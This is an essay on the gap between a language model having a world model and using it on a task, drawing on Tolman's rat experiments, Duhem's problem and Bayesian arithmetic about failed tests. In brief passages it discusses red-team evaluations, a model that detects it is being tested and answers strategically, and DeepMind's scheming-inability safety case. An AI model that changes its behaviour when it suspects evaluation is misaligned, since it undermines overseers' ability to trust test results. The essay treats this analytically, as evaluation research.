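# Why behavioural tests cannot separate having a world model from using it on a task

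## What is the difference between having a world model and using it?

A world model is information inside a system about the states of an environment and how they change, which the system could use to predict or plan. Many artificial intelligence researchers currently study whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, have such models of the situations they write about. Most of the evidence comes from behavioural tests, which score a system's answers without examining its internal states. A low score therefore has at least two possible explanations. The system may have no model of the situation, or it may have one but not use it on the task. Psychologists faced the same ambiguity in experiments with rats in 1930.

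That year Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik, at the University of California, sent three groups of hungry rats through a maze, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* notes, once a day. One group found food at the end every time and another never found any. The remaining group found none for ten days, and then found food from day 11 on. The maze was hard. According to UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, a teaching text from the University of Central Florida, swinging doors and hanging curtains kept a rat from seeing a dead end until it had already turned into it. The experimenters counted wrong turns, and UCF's graphs give these rough averages:

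| Group | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food every day | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from day 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| No food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The late-fed rats first found food at the end of their day 11 run, so they had not yet eaten in the maze when they earned that day's score. After that one meal, they made no more wrong turns than rats that had eaten there eleven times.

Up to day 11, the rats scored poorly because they wandered when there was no food to reach, but anyone who had stopped the experiment on day 10 would probably have concluded that they did not know the maze. As Ormrod (2007) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, Tolman concluded that reward affects performance rather than learning. He called learning that behaviour does not yet reveal "latent learning". Ormrod also points out that the unfed rats improved somewhat, so their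 behaviour did show some of their learning, but far too little of it.

The experiment proves less than many textbooks claim. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 textbooks and objected to the claims that the experiment proves learning needs no reward and that a "cognitive map" of the maze is the only possible explanation. The objection is fair, because one meal might have taught the rats something as well as revealed what they already knew, and the day 12 scores alone do not show whether the rats had a map of the maze or remembered a sequence of turns.

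Later experiments help with both worries. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes one in which thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and some for a sodium solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had worked for sodium pressed more eagerly. The lever now delivered nothing, so they could not have learned about the salt during the test. On the question of a map, Ormrod describes a 1946 study in which Tolman and two colleagues blocked the path their rats had learned and offered eighteen others. Few rats took the alleys next to the blocked one. The most common choice was an alley that pointed straight towards the place where the food had been, as we would expect if the rats had learned a plan of the surroundings rather than a string of turns. The early scores therefore understated what the rats had learned, whether or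 not rats have maps in any richer sense.

### The current state, and what actions do to it

The phrase "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026) criticises this ambiguity in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* and defines the term broadly, as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Experiments on language models mostly concern two narrower things: a representation of the current state and a model of how actions change it. A small grid of words illustrates both.

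| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | apple | chair | river |
| Middle | stone | lamp | horse |
| Bottom | cloud | glove | piano |

A counter starts on "lamp" and moves one cell at a time. Someone calls out two moves, right and then down. A system that represents the current state now represents the counter as being on "piano". A system that models the dynamics represents that moving up from "piano" leads to "horse", moving left leads to "glove", and moving right is impossible. In Zhu's notation, the dynamics are the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, given the current state s and an action a. The system may have to work out s from its past observations and actions.

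A system needs some grasp of the dynamics to keep track of the counter from the moves alone, so knowing the dynamics and knowing the counter's position often go together. But a system might know the whole layout and lose count of the moves, or it might know that the counter is on "piano" because someone said so, and not know what is above it.

Only the dynamics allow planning. Six shortest routes lead from "apple" to "piano", each four moves long. If "chair" becomes impassable, three remain, all beginning with "stone". Unlike a system that has memorised a single route through "chair", a system with a model of the grid can find one of these without trying any out on the board.

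Dolan and Dayan connect Tolman's cognitive map to this kind of planning, which they call model-based control. It needs states, actions, transitions between states, and utilities, which are how much each state is currently worth to the animal. The planner searches ahead through the transitions for the actions that collect the most utility. The worth of action a in state s is the sum of p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) over the possible next states s′, where V(s′) is the utility the animal can expect to collect from s′ onwards. If nothing in the maze has any utility, V is zero everywhere, so every action is worth zero and the transition probabilities don't affect the choice. Under this model, a rat with a perfect map and a rat with none would behave alike until food arrived. Real rats did improve a little without food, perhaps because getting out of the maze is worth something to them.

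### Language models in brief

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the tokens of the user's text, the prompt, through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's internal states, often called hidden states. The model uses them to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

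Suppose the prompt lists only the words the counter lands on during a long walk over the grid: lamp, horse, piano, glove, and so on for hundreds of steps. It doesn't mention the grid. If the model has learned the layout and uses it, then after "piano" it should put nearly all its probability on "horse" and "glove" and very little on "apple". Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) used walks of this kind, over grids of sixteen or twenty-five words and over simple lines, in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*.

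Such a system can hold information in its weights or in what it produces while answering a prompt. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and training adjusts them. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text, then train it further on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Text is full of events, actions and their consequences, and Zhu argues that learning to predict it can teach a model something about how the world behaves, although next-token prediction does not explicitly require a world model. The weights do not change while the model answers a prompt, so whatever it works out about an arbitrary arrangement of words like the one above exists in its internal states for that prompt or in text it has written.

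That last possibility matters for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so a reasoning model could describe the grid in words and then use that description to work out its answer. A behavioural test scores the final output, normally the answer and sometimes the probabilities behind it.

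### Encoded, deployable, used

A model might read a long walk over the grid and then give the wrong word when asked what lies two cells below "apple". An observer who says "it has no world model" could mean any of several things.

The strongest reading is that the layout is not *encoded*, meaning that it is in neither the model's weights nor its internal states. A weaker reading is that the layout is encoded but not *deployable* in this context, so it could not have causally influenced the response. Whether information is deployable depends on the context. The same layout might influence the model's choice of the next word in the walk but have no effect on its answer to a question about cells two steps apart. The weakest reading is that the model did not *use* the layout on this question, whether or not it could have.

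The terms "deployable" and "inert" come from Lepori and colleagues, who found that models sometimes fail to use information that experimenters can read from their internal states. They call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the response, and inert otherwise. This definition treats being able to play that role and actually playing it as the same thing. The two are worth distinguishing because a system may have a world model available and still get its answer some other way.

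*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes a plus-shaped maze in which a rat always starts from the north arm and always finds food in the west arm. The rat can succeed either by heading for the food's location or by turning right at the crossing, and the two strategies produce identical runs during training. To tell them apart, the experimenter starts the rat from the south arm. A rat that heads for the food's location now turns left, into the west arm, while a rat that relies on the turn goes right again, into the east arm. This trial shows which strategy the rat used on that run, but not whether a rat that turned right also had information about where the food was.

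Information that a system used must have been deployable, and deployable information must have been encoded, but neither inference holds in reverse. Evidence that a model has not encoded a layout is therefore also evidence that it could not deploy or use it, while evidence that it did not use the layout on some question does little to settle whether the layout was deployable or encoded. The late-fed rats had encoded a good deal about the maze by day 11, and they used it on day 12, when they had food to run for. Their wrong turns before then don't show whether the information was already deployable. The rats may have been able to run straight to the end but had no reason to, or the information may have become deployable only once food made a difference.

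Part of this difference matches an older distinction in linguistics and psychology between competence and performance. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of the language and performance as the use of it in actual situations. Limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue affect what people say without being part of what they know. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), applies the distinction to machines. It cites Firestone's (2020) argument that comparisons between people and machines should respect it, and gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against attributing human abilities to a machine because its output is fluent, and against dismissing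 an ability because it does not appear in a recognisably human way.

Of Chomsky's two terms, competence is closest to "deployable". Information that is encoded but inert fits neither term well, because it is present but gives the system no ability in that context. Philosophers and engineers can reasonably disagree about whether it counts as a world model. Performance covers more than use, since a model may use the right layout and still make an error when it writes the word.

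When a fluent English speaker garbles a sentence, we have years of their ordinary conversation as evidence that they know English. A language model that fails on a newly invented grid has no comparable record with that grid. Anyone who says the model had the competence but failed to perform needs separate evidence of the competence, because otherwise the same claim could explain away any failure.

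Results on a given task do not, by themselves, distinguish a system that lacks a world model from one that has a world model but did not use it on that task. Nor does a correct answer alone show that a world model produced it. Behaviour can still be useful evidence. Tolman and Honzik counted only wrong turns, but they found the hidden learning by changing the conditions and comparing groups.

The inference worked because the late-fed rats did well once the food appeared. If those rats had made sixteen wrong turns again on day 12, they might have learned no more about the maze than their earlier scores suggested. Or the food might not have tempted them, or one meal might not have been enough to change how they ran.

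## Why does a failed test not show that the world model is absent?

A bad run on day 12 would have been ambiguous because the prediction of a good one rested on more than the rats' knowledge of the maze. Predictions about language models rest on extra assumptions too. Take the question of which word lies two cells below "apple" in the grid, where the right answer is "cloud". A model that has encoded the layout will give that answer only if it also understands the question, draws on the layout, counts two cells correctly and writes the word in a form that the scorer accepts. Let M be the claim that the system has encoded the world model, and let A be all the extra assumptions together. The argument from a failure then runs:

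- If M and A are both true, the system passes.
- The system did not pass.
- So M and A are not both true.

M may be false, or A, or both. To conclude that M is false, an evaluator needs the further premise that A is true.

Philosophers of science know this as Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives one of Duhem's examples, an experiment by Foucault on the nature of light. If light consisted of particles, as Newton thought, it should travel faster in water than in air, and if it consisted of waves, it should travel more slowly. Foucault found that it was slower in water. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle theory, because physicists had derived the prediction from that theory together with the rest of Newton's optics, and any part of the whole might have been at fault. In his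 words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". Foucault had to infer even the speed, from seeing a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

Duhem confined the problem to physics, but in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to everything we believe. If I believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street and then see none, I could give up the belief, or decide that I am on a different street or hallucinating. Quine thought that each response would restore consistency, though he did not think them equally reasonable. Evaluators of language models need only Duhem's narrower point, because they can suspect that a model misread a question without doubting logic or their own eyes.

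Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means the system lacks the capacity. They compare two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of nervousness. In their view, language model researchers are alert to the first case and mostly overlook the second. Failures are harder to interpret when a task requires more abilities. For example, the GAIA benchmark scores whether AI agents complete whole tasks, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) points out that a failure on it does not show which of several abilities was responsible.

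### How much one result should count

Strict logic allows an evaluator to blame A for any failure, however far-fetched the excuse. In practice we want to know how much less likely a failure makes it that the system has the model. That depends on three numbers:

- u is the chance that a system with the model uses it on this test.
- s is the chance that the system passes if it uses the model.
- g is the chance that it passes without using one, by a shortcut or a lucky guess.

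A system with the model can pass in two ways. It may use the model and succeed, which has probability u × s. Or it may not use the model and pass anyway, which has probability (1 − u) × g. Adding the two gives

P(pass | model) = us + (1 − u)g.

For a system without the model, the chance of passing is just g. (This assumes that a system which has a model and ignores it does as well as a system without one, which need not be exactly true.)

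Suppose that u is 0.4, s is 0.9 and g is 0.1, and that before the test we think it equally likely that the system has the model or lacks it. Then a system with the model passes 0.36 + 0.06 = 42% of the time, and a system without it 10% of the time. Imagine 1,000 systems that fit these numbers:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have the model and use it | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Have the model but do not use it | 30 | 270 | 300 |
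| Have no model | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| All systems | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 740 systems that fail, 290 have the world model, so one failure lowers the probability that a system has it from 50% to 39%. Of the 260 that pass, 210 have it, so one pass raises the probability from 50% to 81%.

The same failure bears much more heavily on whether the system used a model. To see this, split u into two steps. Suppose that half of the systems that have encoded the layout could deploy it on this question, and that 80% of those actually do, which again makes 40%. The three claims then fare very differently:

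| Claim about the system | Before the test | After a failure | After a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It has encoded the model | 50% | 39% | 81% |
| It could deploy the model here | 25% | 9% | 71% |
| It used the model here | 20% | 3% | 69% |

An evaluator who sees the failure can be fairly confident that the system did not use a world model on this question, but learns very little about whether it has one.

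The arithmetic is easier to follow in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the system has the model, divided by its probability if the system lacks it. The philosopher Elliott Sober uses this ratio to define the strength of evidence. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. From the formula above, the two ratios are:

- for a pass, 1 + u(s − g)/g
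- for a failure, 1 − u(s − g)/(1 − g)

In the example these come to 4.2 and 0.64. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds where they were.

Both ratios contain u(s − g), the amount by which having the model raises the chance of a pass. If that is close to zero, because systems seldom use the model or because using it hardly helps, neither a pass nor a failure is much evidence about whether a system has the model. The ratios have different denominators, and a pass is stronger evidence when g is small, since few systems without a model would pass. If shortcuts raise g to 0.4, the ratio for a pass falls from 4.2 to 1.5, and a pass raises the probability of a model only to 60%. A failure on that easier test lowers it to 40%, about the same as a failure on the original test.

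According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. This amounts to setting u and s to 1 and g to 0 in the formula. The scores may not make either error obvious. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that factors irrelevant to the capacity under test are hard to detect because they can help or hinder performance.

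Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same ratio to safety tests, in which evaluators try to provoke a harmful output and often get none. Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. In one illustration, a testing campaign draws out the harm 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one, so a campaign that finds nothing provides 3.17 bits of evidence. The grid example uses the same values for s and g, so a failure there would also provide 3.17 bits if systems with the world model always used it. With u at 0.4, a failure provides 0.63 bits, a fifth as much.

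### Why ten failures may count for little more than one

Asking more questions seems like the obvious remedy. If each failure multiplies the odds that the system has a world model by 0.64, ten failures multiply them by 0.64^10, or about 0.012. The probability that it has one falls to about 1%, which most people would consider conclusive.

But this assumes that each question gives the system a fresh chance to use its model. Often it won't. If the wording of the prompt kept the model out of play on the first question, the same wording may well keep it out on the other nine. Take the extreme case, in which a system uses its model on all ten questions or on none of them. The probability that a system with the model fails all ten is then

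u(1 − s)¹⁰ + (1 − u)(1 − g)¹⁰.

The first term is negligible, because a system that used its model would almost never fail ten times in a row. The second term is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. A system without the model fails all ten with probability 0.35, so the likelihood ratio is 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6, and the probability that the system has a model is 37.5%. The first failure alone lowered this probability to 39%, so the other nine lowered it by less than two percentage points.

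No number of further questions of this sort would push the ratio below 0.6, which is 1 − u. The reason is that a share 1 − u of the systems with a model behave on this test exactly like systems without one. Ten failures, or ten thousand, can rule out every system that has the model and uses it here, but they cannot touch the rest. How low the probability of a model can go therefore depends on u, as these figures for the same s and g show:

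| u | After one failure | After ten, if each question is a fresh chance | After ten, if use is all or none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 48% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 39% | 1% | 37.5% |
| 0.7 | 27% | under 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 17% | under 0.1% | 9% |

Real tests presumably fall somewhere between the last two columns. Suppose u is 0.4 and the ten questions come in five pairs, with use of the model in effect settled separately for each pair. After ten failures, the probability that the system has a model is then about 7%. If the questions come in two batches of five instead, it is 26%. The probability depends on how many separate occasions the test provides for using the model, and the number of questions can be a poor guide to that.

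Sampling the questions at random does not solve this. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, lists independent sampling of test items as one of the few conditions for a valid test that language model researchers know well. An evaluator could draw ten pairs of cells from the grid at random and still present them all in a format that never leads the system to use its world model.

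Kaur recommends that safety evaluators use a standard statistical correction for related items. For a cluster of m items whose results have correlation ρ, the correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Twenty-five prompts written from one template, with a correlation of only 0.1, count as about seven independent prompts. In the all-or-none example, the results of systems with the model have a correlation of 0.63, so the ten questions count as 1.5. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate, and here its count is too high, because about 1.2 independent failures would give the exact ratio of 0.6.

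Kaur also discusses a model that detects it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation. All the results then depend on that one choice, so adding more results cannot provide more information about the model than the choice does. The 1 − u floor arises for the same reason. The results can at most show whether the system used a world model on the test, and non-use is only weak evidence that it has none.

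*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested models on false-belief situations, both as questions to answer and as tasks in which the model had to act. It measured how much failing the question version of an item raised the chance of failing the matching task. Failing the question predicted failing the task fairly well for models of middling performance, but this relationship did not hold for the best and worst models. The result makes it unsafe to multiply the probabilities of the two failures as if they were independent. It does not prove that the models left a capacity unused, because failures can also occur together when some items are harder than others.

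The same difficulty arises in real safety arguments. Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Part of the evidence was that the model did poorly on tests of stealth and awareness of its own situation. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, objected among other things that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested.

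### Where the value of u has to come from

So far the example has taken u as known, but an evaluator may have little idea whether a certain kind of prompt ever leads a system to use a world model. Suppose there is an even chance that it never does, and an even chance that it does so 80% of the time, independently on each question. On average u is still 0.4, and one failure still lowers the probability that the system has a world model to 39%. Ten failures lower it only to 33%, even though each question was a new chance to use the model, because the evaluator mostly concludes from them that the prompt doesn't work. Uncertainty about u therefore sets a separate floor on how far repeated failures can lower the probability.

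We cannot estimate u from the failures, because a low u is one of the disputed explanations for them. After ten independent failures, someone convinced that the system has a world model could lower u from 0.4 to 0.05. That would raise the probability that it has one from 1% to 39%. Gershman (2019) examines how people protect their theories with extra assumptions of this kind. He notes that psychologists commonly regard this as a flaw in human reasoning, but that such assumptions can also lead to discoveries.

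Astronomy has examples of both a good and a bad excuse for a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly went unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers could not have told the good excuse from the bad one by studying those orbits alone, so they had to look for the planets.

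Lowering u ad hoc to explain failures also weakens the evidence from successes. If u is only 0.05, a pass on one question raises the probability that the system has a world model from 50% to 58%, compared with 81% before the revision. A believer who dismisses failures because the system hardly ever uses its model should therefore give little weight to an occasional success. A sceptic who assumes that u is close to 1 must justify that value too.

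Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, doubts that calculations like these solve Duhem's problem. She argues that reconstructing the episode in degrees of belief does not determine which hypothesis is to blame, whereas scientists often find out by testing the extra assumptions separately. I think she is right that assigning blame depends on such tests, because the formula distributes blame according to the values put into it, and if those are guesses, so is the result. But the formula does show which assumption most needs separate testing. For failures that is usually u, which an evaluator might estimate from systems already known to have the model, or by looking inside the system.

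### One score, several systems

A test of a thousand questions would give a precise pass rate, but the precision does not help much if nobody knows u, s and g separately. All of these systems pass 42% of the time:

| System | u | s | g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the model and uses it on some questions | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Has the model, seldom uses it, and has some shortcuts | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
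| Has the model and always uses it, but often slips | 1 | 0.42 | any |
| Has only shortcuts | no model | no model | 0.42 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia introduces underdetermination with a shopping bill. If apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and you spent $10 on them, you cannot have bought six oranges, but you may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. A pass rate of 42% similarly rules out many explanations, such as a system that always uses its model and passes 90% of the time when it does. If an evaluator knew from other work that shortcuts could not achieve more than 10%, a steady 42% over a thousand questions would be excellent evidence that the system was using something better than those shortcuts. Without that knowledge, the score fits the first and last rows of the table equally well.

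The questions a system passes and the way its score changes with the conditions can narrow the choice further, as they did for Tolman's rats. Separating the rows may still require another type of evidence. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), for instance, argued that the language models of its time lacked robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks, and that they often failed to learn representations that would let them generalise. It relied on both adversarial stimuli, which are inputs designed to make a system fail, and studies of the models' internals. Failures on varied inputs can support the first claim by themselves, because robust competence concerns what a system reliably does. The second claim is about what the models contain, so it has to rest mainly on the internal studies.

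One could object that the first and last rows do not describe meaningfully different systems. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble the human capacity. He prefers to define such capacities by their relations to one another and to observable tasks. This objection is reasonable for "reasoning" but weaker for the layout of nine words, because a researcher can state exactly what information the system would have to contain and then look for it.

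### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

A failed test is still evidence against a world model. If a pass would make a model more probable, a failure must make it less probable, because the two possible changes, weighted by their chances, have to cancel out. In the original example, there is a 26% chance of a pass, which would raise the probability of a model by 31 points, and a 74% chance of a failure, which would lower it by 11. Multiplying each chance by its change gives about 8 points. The failure changes the probability only a little because we already expected it.

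A failure again multiplies the odds that the system has a model by 1 − u(s − g)/(1 − g). The sceptic's argument is strong when u and s are both near 1, and has no force when u is zero. A failure can even be evidence for a model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a representation's effect on behaviour depends on the procedure that uses it. A person who holds a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Likewise, a system might have the grid of words upside down relative to the question, and name the word above whenever the evaluator asks for the word below. If it then passes only 5% of the time on questions with four options, where guessing would pass 25%, s is less than g, and a failure makes it slightly more probable that the system has a model. Such cases are probably rare, but a score well below chance is worth investigating.

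In DeepMind's safety argument, Barrett and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on stealth gave moderate support to the claim that it does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. They judged the support weak for the claim that the model lacks such stealth where it would matter in deployment. As in the formula, they considered how much more expected the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. But they declined to publish numbers in their main assessment, partly because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Anyone who applies the formula to a real system should be similarly cautious about precise results.

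A failed test can be useful even when it is weak evidence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer examines a dispute in the study of the Earth's distant past, where researchers often cite missing evidence even though they had no strong reason to expect to find any. By the likelihood ratio, they should learn little from not finding it. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a structure for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses. If a system fails to name what lies two cells below "apple", an evaluator can likewise check whether it understood the question, whether it had room to work out the answer, and whether the scorer would have recognised "cloud" if the system had written it.

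## What else does a test measure besides the world model?

Understanding the question and counting the cells correctly are examples of what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary factors, which affect a score but aren't what the test is meant to measure. They describe three kinds that affect language models. Task demands are things a system must do to pass besides using the capacity under test. Computational bottlenecks limit how much processing it can do before it answers. Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside the system disrupts another that would have given the right answer. Any of these can lower u, the chance that a system with a world model uses it on the test, or s, the chance that the system passes if it uses its world model.

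Someone defending a system can blame any failure on some other demand of the test, so evaluators need a rule for which demands to excuse. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary, and so excusable, if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the capacity the evaluator wants to measure. Whether it is independent depends on what the evaluator claims to be measuring. Counting two cells is auxiliary if the claim is that the system has encoded the layout. But if the claim is that the system can plan routes several moves long, keeping count is part of that capacity, and a system that loses count has failed at planning.

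Millière and Rathkopf also give a causal version of the rule, under which a demand is auxiliary for a particular system if the failure comes from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. The causal and conceptual versions can classify the same failure differently. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles false-belief stories, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and the model must work out where the owner will look. They found one group of components that tracks a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, and another, in later layers, that retrieves the word for the answer. Suppose the word-retrieving components fail. Under the conceptual rule, word retrieval is an auxiliary demand,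 because finding a word is conceptually independent of understanding beliefs. Under the causal rule it is not, because the same components contribute to every success. The conceptual rule is more useful for someone who wants to know whether the model represents the owner's belief.

### Asking for a judgement

Developmental psychologists worried about task demands long before anyone tested language models. Infants of six to nine months will look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the name themselves, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish task demands from difficulty. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand without changing the arithmetic.

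An evaluator can often test a language model without the added demand of answering a question. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the evaluator can check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". If the evaluator instead quotes those words in a prompt and asks which word is most likely to come next, the model has to report on the sentence rather than continue it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call this a metalinguistic judgement.

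The study compared direct probability measurement with prompting on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. One experiment tested the models on predicting the last word of 384 simple sentences and 222 items from recent news. Another used 395 pairs of endings, one plausible and one not, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The grammar tests used 735 pairs like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The direct method counted a success if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The prompts asked whether a sentence was good English, or which of two was better, with three wordings of each question.

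Direct measurement gave the best results in nearly every comparison. The models judged grammar better when they saw both sentences together than when they saw one alone. Their answers correlated more weakly with the direct measurements as the task and its prompt became less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to judge grammar on request is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammatical rule. Other researchers had used prompts to conclude that models lack this kind of knowledge.

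The direct method has task demands too. In a smaller experiment in Mandarin, GPT-3.5 compared sentences correctly about 60% of the time by direct measurement and 80% when prompted. Hu and Levy suggest that OpenAI had optimised the model for English, and that the prompt helped by putting some Chinese text before the sentence.

The linguist Roni Katzir argued that such excuses do not apply to language models. In his view, a person who misreads a sentence may recover with more time, but a language model always completes its calculation, so its errors must reflect its competence. Hu and Levy reply that the probabilities a model assigns to a sentence may reflect information that it fails to use when it answers a question about that sentence. They also note that models correct some errors after seeing examples or writing out their reasoning. Katzir is right that no distraction or fatigue interrupts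 the calculation. But the model makes a different calculation for each prompt, so information that affects its probabilities for a sentence may not affect its answer to a question about it.

Hu and Frank asked whether task demands affect weak models more than strong ones. They compared models of different sizes, and the same models at different stages of training. They repeated the comparison of prompts with probabilities, and also compared free answers with a choice between given options. One type of item was a trick question, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, and the correct one is $1.50. In the easier format, a model passed if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Scores were higher with the less demanding method, and the gap was largest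 for models with fewer weights or less training. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference in knowledge between large and small models.

When a test offers a choice, a system can pass by guessing. Suppose the change of format raises u from 0.4 to 0.9, but also raises g, the chance of passing without a world model, from 0.1 to 0.5. Let s stay at 0.9 and the probability of a model start at 50%. A failure now lowers that probability to 22%, compared with 39% in the demanding format. A pass raises it to only 63%, compared with 81%. The better format may therefore depend on whether the evaluator wants to learn from failures or from passes.

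Some models cannot follow an answer format at all. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, may be unable to answer a false-belief question in the required form and still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to possible endings. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, scored 17 models on 192 stories by such probabilities. In one story, Ed puts his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. In some versions Ed watches her do it, and in others he doesn't see it. The model then completes either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". For OLMo 2, an open model, in its version with 13 billion weights, the share of correct answers after initial training was:

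| | "goes to get" | "thinks" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner did not see the move | 54% | 94% |
| The owner saw the move | 90% | 19% |

An evaluator who used only the top right cell would have concluded that the model understood false beliefs very well. With "goes to get", the same model scored at about chance on the same events. Because the evaluation read the probabilities, the model didn't have to follow an answer format, but changing a single verb could still change the result.

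### Instructions and hidden steps

Comparisons between people and models are unfair if the people get more help. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues that tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, in which the verb must agree with a subject many words earlier. The people did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no introduction to the task. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

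The examples may have taught the models something, just as one meal may have taught Tolman's rats something. But training may have taught the people something too, so Lampinen's comparison is fairer than the original whether or not the models learned from the examples. It doesn't show how much of the models' final score reflects what they could already do.

Sometimes a model leaves something out because the evaluator didn't ask for it. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompts described a problem, such as an unexpected challenge or a deadline someone was struggling to meet, without hinting at a kind of solution. None of the answers solved the problem by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else without a cause. When Shigemura asked directly for examples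 of such solutions, the three models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials.

Shigemura classified all the answers alone, counted doubtful cases as absent, and ran the direct questions as an informal check. The study also concerns types of solution, which are much simpler than world models, but the contrast is still clear. From 300 answers without a case, Shigemura calculates that the true rate under such prompts is probably below 1.2%. That bound applies to what the models produce when nobody asks for miracles, and a larger sample would not have revealed that they knew about them. Models may also answer differently because they suspect a test, and an evaluator who misses this may mistake a choice of answer for a lack of knowledge.

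A test can also contain a step that its designers hardly noticed because people find it easy. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on new analogy problems, including some made from strings of letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models similar problems with the alphabet in a scrambled order. If the order is X L K W B F Z T N D H and XLK becomes XLB, then FZT should become FZD, because D comes two places after T. The models did much worse on these problems, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

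Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version tests counting as well as analogy. They think a model may correctly infer that the last letter moves two places but fail to find the new letter, because language models count unreliably without help such as a program they can run. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. People also have to keep track of places, but this hardly affects them because they can look back at the printed alphabet.

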